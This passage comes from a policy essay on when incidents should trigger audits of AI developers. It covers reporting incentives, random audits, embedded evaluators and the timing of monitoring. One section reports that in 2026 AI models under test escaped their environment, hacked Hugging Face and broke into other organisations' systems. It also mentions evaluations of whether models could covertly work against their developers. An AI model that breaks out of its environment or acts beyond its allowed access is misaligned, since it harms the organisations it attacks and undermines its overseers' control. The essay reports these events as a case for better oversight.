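One discarded case was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude it because AI did not cause the attack. An audit trigger should arguably count such a case, since it concerns the internal procedures that auditors would examine.

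Gomez and colleagues then compared their criteria with the EU and Californian rules and found several ways the rules could miss incidents. Both sets of rules mostly require confirmed harm, but a developer that sees a thief copy its model weights may never learn what the thief does with them. The paper quotes the definition in California's whistleblower provisions, which includes property damage from stolen weights, but the definition that governs developers' reports covers only death and injury. Some of the EU's legal tests, such as whether an event infringed obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, are hard to apply quickly. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but a breach that harmed 10,000 users could fall well below them.

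The rules also assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and an assessor who looked at each image separately might consider most of them minor. Financial firms in the EU, by contrast, must combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

Other harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule would be useless if it either treated this as a permanent emergency or ignored it. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal range for such harms and acting when their rate, severity or distribution moves outside it, much as the Poisson trigger does for incidents.

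The test helps find gaps, but ten selected cases can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The results also depend on judgement. Neither the deepfake case nor a case about psychological harm reached the required severity in any single category of harm, but both led to escalation once the assessors combined many small events.

Combining events across companies is even harder because it requires shared definitions and data-sharing agreements. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and investigative journalists found them.

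### Harm that comes late or only once

An incident count gives no warning of a disaster that has never happened before. Suppose skipping safety tests raises a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a quarter, and only a catastrophe triggers an audit. A violator would face an audit about once every 50 quarters, so the fine would have to exceed 100 to outweigh a compliance cost of 2. After a catastrophe, the developer might not have enough money left to pay the fine. The trigger also works poorly for slow harms, because the developer may have replaced the model, or its managers may have left, before the count rises.

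Counting near misses as well can help because they are more common than harmful incidents and come earlier. Suppose there are nine near misses for every harmful incident, so that the five developers average 40 events a quarter instead of four. A trigger at 51 gives false alarms in about 5% of quarters, as before. But it now fires in about 35% of quarters when one developer's rate doubles, up from 11%, and almost always when all five rates double.

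According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI rules require developers to report near misses. Under the EU's code, developers are asked for data on near misses only when these are connected with a serious incident. Near misses are also the easiest events to hide, since they leave no victim who might complain.

### When honest reporting pays

A developer has a reason to hide incidents if it knows that reporting them leads to audits. Suppose it has found an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Let L be what it loses if the regulator learns of the incident, including the disruption of an audit and any fine for skipped tests. Let u be the probability that a hidden incident is discovered anyway, and H the extra penalty for hiding it.

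Reporting costs L for certain. Hiding costs L + H with probability u. A developer that cares only about money reports when

L < u(L + H), or H > L(1 − u)/u.

For example, suppose an audit causes disruption worth 1 and u is 0.25. A compliant developer loses only the disruption, so any penalty above 3 makes it report. A violator would also pay the fine of 10, so its L is 11 and the penalty has to exceed 33. With a penalty between 3 and 33, the count would include only compliant developers' incidents.

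There are several ways to close this gap:

- Better protection for whistleblowers could raise u. At 0.60, a penalty of 7.4 would be enough to make the violator report.
- The regulator could halve the fine for skipped tests when a developer reports its own incident. The violator then loses 6 by reporting, and a penalty above 13 is enough. Waiving the whole fine would make reporting worthwhile without any penalty for hiding, but violators could then escape punishment by reporting.
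- A shared count whose running total stays secret would make each report less risky. In the Poisson example, one more report lifts the total from seven to eight only 6% of the time, so the violator's expected loss falls from 11 to about 0.65 and a penalty of 2 is enough. With separate triggers at four, a developer that has already reported three incidents knows that the next report will bring an audit.

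California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million. If a hidden incident has a 25% chance of coming to light, the penalty alone deters hiding only if reporting would cost the developer less than about $330,000. A developer may still report to protect its reputation or because its staff want to obey the law.

A penalty for hiding incidents, however large, won't make a developer look for them. If a developer doesn't monitor its models, it loses L only when an incident comes to light some other way, which happens with probability u. Its expected loss is therefore uL, and the penalty for hiding, H, never applies. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for incidents the developer doesn't discover.

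A trigger based on reported incidents could make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose developer A averages 0.8 incidents a quarter and finds them all, while developer B averages 1.6 and finds 25% of them. Both report everything they find. If each developer is audited when its own reported count reaches four in a quarter, A is about twelve times as likely to be audited as B.

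A duty to monitor addresses this more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers that sign the EU's code must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated.

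### Penalties and protections in other industries

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that few systems combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable for them, because the two aims call for different designs. Nobody will learn much from a voluntary system run by the regulator if the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. This conclusion is based on a comparison of system designs, which does not measure how many reports a given fine would prevent.

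Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots are seldom to blame for hitting a bird and have little to lose by reporting it, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how readily an AI company would report its own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the wildlife reports and added information to another 7%. When more than one group can report an incident, it is harder for any one of them to hide it.

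AI regulators have adopted some of these protections. The European Commission says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the developer could still be fined for the conduct behind it. California keeps incident reports out of public records and forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies that evaluate models get no such protection, though they may be among the first to see a problem. It also says it is unclear what will happen after somebody files a report.

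### The escaped agents of 2026

A few serious events, rather than an incident count, triggered Europe's first major inquiry into AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Two models had generated more than 700 agents that joined the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

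Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

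The AI Office sent its requests for information because it judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November and received replies on 24 November. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had sent only requests for information so far, and people familiar with its plans said that formal proceedings might not start until January.

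The companies had identified themselves, but more than four months after the first disclosure the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and it was unclear whether it had the power to act. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing, according to Constantin. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A law that made an escape from a test environment grounds for an audit would settle in advance whether a regulator could act on one.

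The serious events also led the Commission to ask for a count. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists in November that the incident reports coming in did not give an overall picture. The new questions therefore asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

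Virkkunen also said that other companies had experienced incidents, but the November questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already disclosed theirs. Other developers may conclude that they can avoid an investigation by not reporting incidents. If the Commission imposes fines, it could weaken that impression by reducing them for prompt disclosure and by penalising any developer found to have hidden a similar escape.

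## Triggers compared with random audits and resident evaluators

As the European Commission's slow response to the escaped agents suggests, an alarm achieves little unless someone acts on it. The argument for a trigger rests on four premises:

- Audits are scarce, so the regulator can't examine every developer all the time.
- The indicator is informative, meaning that it moves when developers break the rule.
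- The response comes in time to prevent harm.
- The regulator follows through once the indicator crosses the threshold.

If the regulator had enough capacity to audit every developer, it could ignore the indicator. If one of the other premises fails, the trigger saves money mainly by missing violations. Random audits and evaluators who work permanently inside a developer don't need a trigger, but both have weaknesses.

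### Random audits

In the five-developer example, a random-audit floor just above 20% makes every developer comply, at a cost of about 3 per round. Adding a trigger to this floor provides no further deterrence because all five already comply.

The trigger becomes useful if the budget is too small for a 20% floor. Suppose the regulator can afford routine audits at a rate of only 10%, plus a reserve for the rare rounds in which the trigger fires. The floor alone would deter nobody, since the expected fine would be 1. With the trigger as well, a violator that escapes the routine audit still gets caught if at least one of the other four developers has also violated. It is indifferent between complying and violating when

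0.10 + 0.90(1 − p⁴) = 0.20,

which gives a compliance rate p of about 0.971.

| Policy | Compliance | Violations per round | Harm | Cost of reading and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 0.946 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 10% floor and trigger | 0.971 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Floor just above 20% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Adding the small floor to the trigger nearly halves the number of violations. But the combination costs only 0.4 per round less than the full floor, which would end violations altogether. With these numbers, a regulator that can commit to random audits should stop paying for the indicator. The combination makes more sense if the indicator is very cheap, or if the regulator is short of auditors rather than money.

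Random audits also work better than a shared trigger in a large industry. With 25 developers, a minimum audit rate of 20% costs 15 per round and still deters everyone, because each developer's risk of being audited doesn't depend on what its rivals do. The trigger alone would leave about five violations per round, causing roughly 100 in harm.

Routine audits also let developers tell whether the regulator is still at work, which they can't tell from a trigger alone. With a 10% floor and four rounds a year, the chance that none of the five developers has a routine audit is 12% over one year and 1.5% over two. Two years without a routine audit would therefore be good evidence that the regulator had given up.

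The floor depends heavily on the regulator continuing to audit developers even when they all comply. Fines also have to be large enough. If the fine were 4 instead of 10, the floor would have to rise to 50% and would cost 7.5 per round.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested something close to a random floor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. For two years, half of the plants received enough extra inspections to bring them up to the legal minimum, and the regulator had to spread these inspections randomly across the group. In the other half, officials decided which plants to inspect, and 44% of plants were inspected less than once a year.

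Inspections more than doubled in the first group, and the plants noticed the increase. The regulator cited more than twice as many of them for violations. But compliance rose by only four percentage points, a borderline significant result, and average emissions did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants already close to the legal limit.

In the inspection game, extra inspections deter a plant only if a penalty follows, which may explain this result. Gujarat's regulator mostly reserved severe penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants whose pollution was at least five times the legal limit. The random inspections found many more ordinary violations but no more of these extreme cases, and the number of costly penalties did not rise. For most violators, the regulator had doubled the chance of an audit while the effective fine stayed close to zero.

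Duflo and colleagues also estimated what inspections cost the plants, including lost profits from temporary closures. The average inspection cost a plant about $1,340 in the random group and $2,650 where officials chose most of the targets. The researchers interpret the difference as the value of discretion, because officials who knew the area could find the extreme polluters. This measure reflects the regulator's priorities rather than an inspection's benefit to the public.

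The experiment therefore supports using information to choose whom to audit, which is also the purpose of a trigger. But the officials drew on each plant's history, past readings and public complaints, and followed no fixed threshold. Random audits are also less likely to miss the worst offender in an industry of five developers than in one of more than 20,000 plants. With a 20% chance of a random audit each quarter, an AI developer would have a 17% chance of avoiding one for two years.

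### What happens after the inspectors leave

A trigger concentrates audits in short bursts, so its value depends partly on how developers behave once the audits end. From December 2015 to late 2017, China's central government sent inspection teams to one province after another for four to five weeks at a time. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) compared the timing of these visits with pollution readings from coal power plants. Sulphur dioxide fell by 25–27% during the inspections and returned to its earlier level about two months after the inspectors left.

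Inspectors punished more than 29,000 companies, and the authorities detained 1,527 people. But the plants responded with short-term measures that also reduced their electricity output, and after the inspections their activity rose above its earlier level. Karplus and Wu conclude that managers already knew how to pollute less but lacked a lasting reason to do so. Plants that answered to the central government, which had ordered the crackdown, returned to their earlier practices fastest.

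AI developers could easily do the same. Safety tests cost money for every new model, so a developer could run all of them on the model under audit and skip them on the next one. A regulator could reduce this temptation by keeping audits frequent for a year or so after the trigger fires.

The Chinese evidence is less informative about whether a trigger deters violations. The timing of the visits did not depend on how much a particular city had polluted, so a plant could not avoid a visit by keeping its pollution low. A trigger would make visits depend on pollution, and in Franckx's model firms comply because of that link.

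### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside an AI developer can see problems that no outside indicator would detect. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators permanently inside frontier AI companies, with banking supervision as the precedent. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access.

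OpenAI followed a month later, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

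The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms at OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
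|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions; findings from staff interviews need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request redactions |

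All three evaluators can tell the public when restrictions have affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this a "meta-transparency" right and treats it as essential. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it accepts no payment from OpenAI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which employees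 Apollo can speak to.

### What insiders can find, and what they can do about it

METR's earlier work at Anthropic, which was separate from the new arrangement, suggests what inside access can add. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

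In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator relying on the public report would have had a weaker reason to start an audit than the people who could see the underlying data. Resident evaluators could therefore be valuable just for checking whether a developer's figures have crossed a threshold.

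METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusions. A public regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version without making trade secrets public.

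Access is also of limited use without time and good tools. Researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results often lacked key details or were wrong.

A more serious weakness is that the evaluators in Amodei's proposal can investigate and report but can't make a developer do anything. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking law, contrasts them with bank examiners in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or replace its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. If AI companies also choose the evaluators and remain free to ignore them, Hill says, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

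In the inspection game, resident evaluators raise the chance of detecting a violation but do not add a fine. Suppose a resident team notices 80% of violations and the only penalty is bad publicity. If complying costs 2, the publicity must cost the developer more than 2.5 to deter a violation. If redactions keep half of the findings from the public, that figure rises to 5. A company preparing to sell shares might lose that much, but another might not. A legal duty to pass findings to a regulator that can impose fines would make deterrence less dependent on publicity.

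Resident evaluators also use the most staff. Six people at each of five developers would make a permanent staff of 30. If each team cost as much per round as one audit, the total would be 15, five times the cost of the random floor. In the basic example, the extra spending would add no deterrence, because random audits already deter everyone. It becomes worthwhile when an occasional audit would miss the violation or come too late. A regulator could reduce the cost by using compute or incident figures to decide which developers need a resident team.

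Hill warns that permanent supervision has not prevented major bank failures, and that critics often accuse supervisors of growing too close to the banks. Rotating the evaluators might help, although each new team would need time to learn how the developer works.

### Licensed private auditors

Under other proposals, the government would license private organisations to do the auditing. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers pay for oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for spending thresholds, supports a version called "private governance". The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets it approve up to five private organisations.

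These proposals would make audits less scarce, because the industry would pay and new auditors could enter the market. But developers would usually choose their own auditor, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly reports from private auditors, whose conflicts of interest made the reports inaccurate. Duflo and colleagues describe a separate experiment that made the auditors answer more to the regulator and depend less on the plants. The auditors then reported more truthfully and pollution fell, which doubling the regulator's own inspections had not achieved. This suggests that an AI regulator should assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a common fund, even if the developers provide the money.

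AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have reason to examine developers carefully. This incentive stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what the insurer can pay. An insurer with capital of 50 would lose 50 whether a disaster cost 50 or 1,000.

Some audits may be unsuitable for private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and nuclear power. Public bodies were more closely involved where the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, and the risks were uncertain or likely to fall on outsiders. The comparison covers who does the auditing, not how well it works. Based on it, they recommend that public bodies carry out the safety-critical tests that require access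 to a model's internals, while private auditors could handle governance and security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to do this.

### Violations that change after a sanction

In the models so far, an audit that finds a violation also resolves it. A developer might instead change the violation just enough that the regulator has to discover it again. For example, a developer fined for skipping a test could substitute a weaker test that looks similar on paper.

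*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can pay to redesign its harmful conduct after the regulator catches and sanctions it. When the law limits the size of sanctions, there are three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, it does harm until the regulator catches it, or it keeps redesigning.

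In a simplified example with invented numbers, the speed of detection can determine which of these outcomes occurs. Suppose a violation earns a developer 1 per month, the fine is 3, and a redesign costs 2. A first violation is profitable if it lasts more than three months on average. A redesigned violation must last more than five, because it also has to cover the cost of the redesign.

| Average time to detection | What the developer does | Fines per year |
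|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Violates and keeps redesigning | 1.5 |
| 6 months | Violates and keeps redesigning | 2 |
| 4 months | Violates until caught, then stops | One fine in total |
| 2 months | Complies | None |

Cutting detection time from eight months to six gives the regulator more work without reducing harm, since the developer is in violation all the time either way. The developer stops redesigning only when detection takes less than five months. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of minimum investment in their model, below which extra monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

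The minimum rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, if the cost of a redesign fell from 2 to 0.5, the developer would keep redesigning even when detection took four months.

More monitoring also does little if people must review every warning and there are too few reviewers. Suppose a monitoring system flags 100 cases a month, ten of them real violations, and reviewers can examine 20. They find two violations on average. If the regulator expands monitoring so that it flags 200 cases, 20 of them real, the reviewers still find only two on average. Cutting the false flags in the original system from 90 to 30 would raise that to five.

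These results are a problem for triggers in particular, because when the indicator is fixed, a developer knows what the regulator is watching, and a redesigned violation may not move the indicator at all. The simulation of firms clustering just inside a legal limit suggests the same problem. Random audits and resident evaluators can cover conduct that the indicator misses, if the auditors are allowed to look beyond the original violation.

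### A shrinking time to respond

A response that is fast enough today may be too slow in two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses this problem for two rival states that agree to pause frontier AI development. The model does not cover companies or fines. If one state secretly resumes development, the other can respond only by restarting its own programme, and must do so before the cheater catches up.

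In the main example, one state is six months behind the other. If the trailing state cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. But both states keep adding chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins later therefore closes the same capability gap faster.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each state, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and an open race is worth 1.0. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month and the response window is w months, the chance that a breakout goes undetected is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay when

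3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Each state gains 1.5 from cooperation and pays 27m for monitoring, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up, in months | Monitoring rate needed | Can the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
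| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The agreement becomes too expensive to monitor once the response window drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart, that point comes earlier, at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, and if the cost doubles, the agreement can't begin.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The result also assumes that overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that overtakes the leader during the leader's 36-month pause still does not reach the most advanced level first.

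A regulator of companies could face a similar problem with a fixed deadline. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and the law gives auditors 60 days from the start of the run to respond. If the developer's computing power doubles every six months, the same run takes about 23 days a year later, and the developer finishes long before the auditors have to act. The run would use the same amount of compute in both years, so the indicator would not show that the deadline had become too long.

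### When harm cannot be undone

Late detection matters most when nobody can repair the damage. A trigger prevents harm directly only if the regulator can read the indicator, complete the audit and enforce a remedy before the harm occurs. With a quarterly incident count, up to three months could pass before the regulator saw the problem. If auditors then took 60 days to start and a month to finish, the process could take six months, which would be too late to prevent irreversible harm that a model could do within four.

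The prospect of a fine may still deter the developer, but delay also weakens this deterrent if the regulator values catching violators for the harm it prevents. In the running example, suppose 40% of violations have already done their damage by the time the regulator reads the indicator. The average benefit of catching a violator then falls from 10 to 6, so the regulator waits for three violators instead of two before auditing. Compliance drops from 0.946 to 0.79, and violations almost quadruple. If the average benefit fell below 3, the regulator would not audit at all.

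Even when a trigger works as intended, some violations still occur (0.27 per round in the running example). If each violation had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one over ten years of quarterly rounds would be about 10%. Gan's model has the same limitation. At the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either state would pay for.

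For harm of this kind, the regulator has to check the developer's work before the dangerous step. Figures for training compute are available early enough for the regulator to identify which developers need that check. The regulator would then need legal power to delay a release until the auditors finish.
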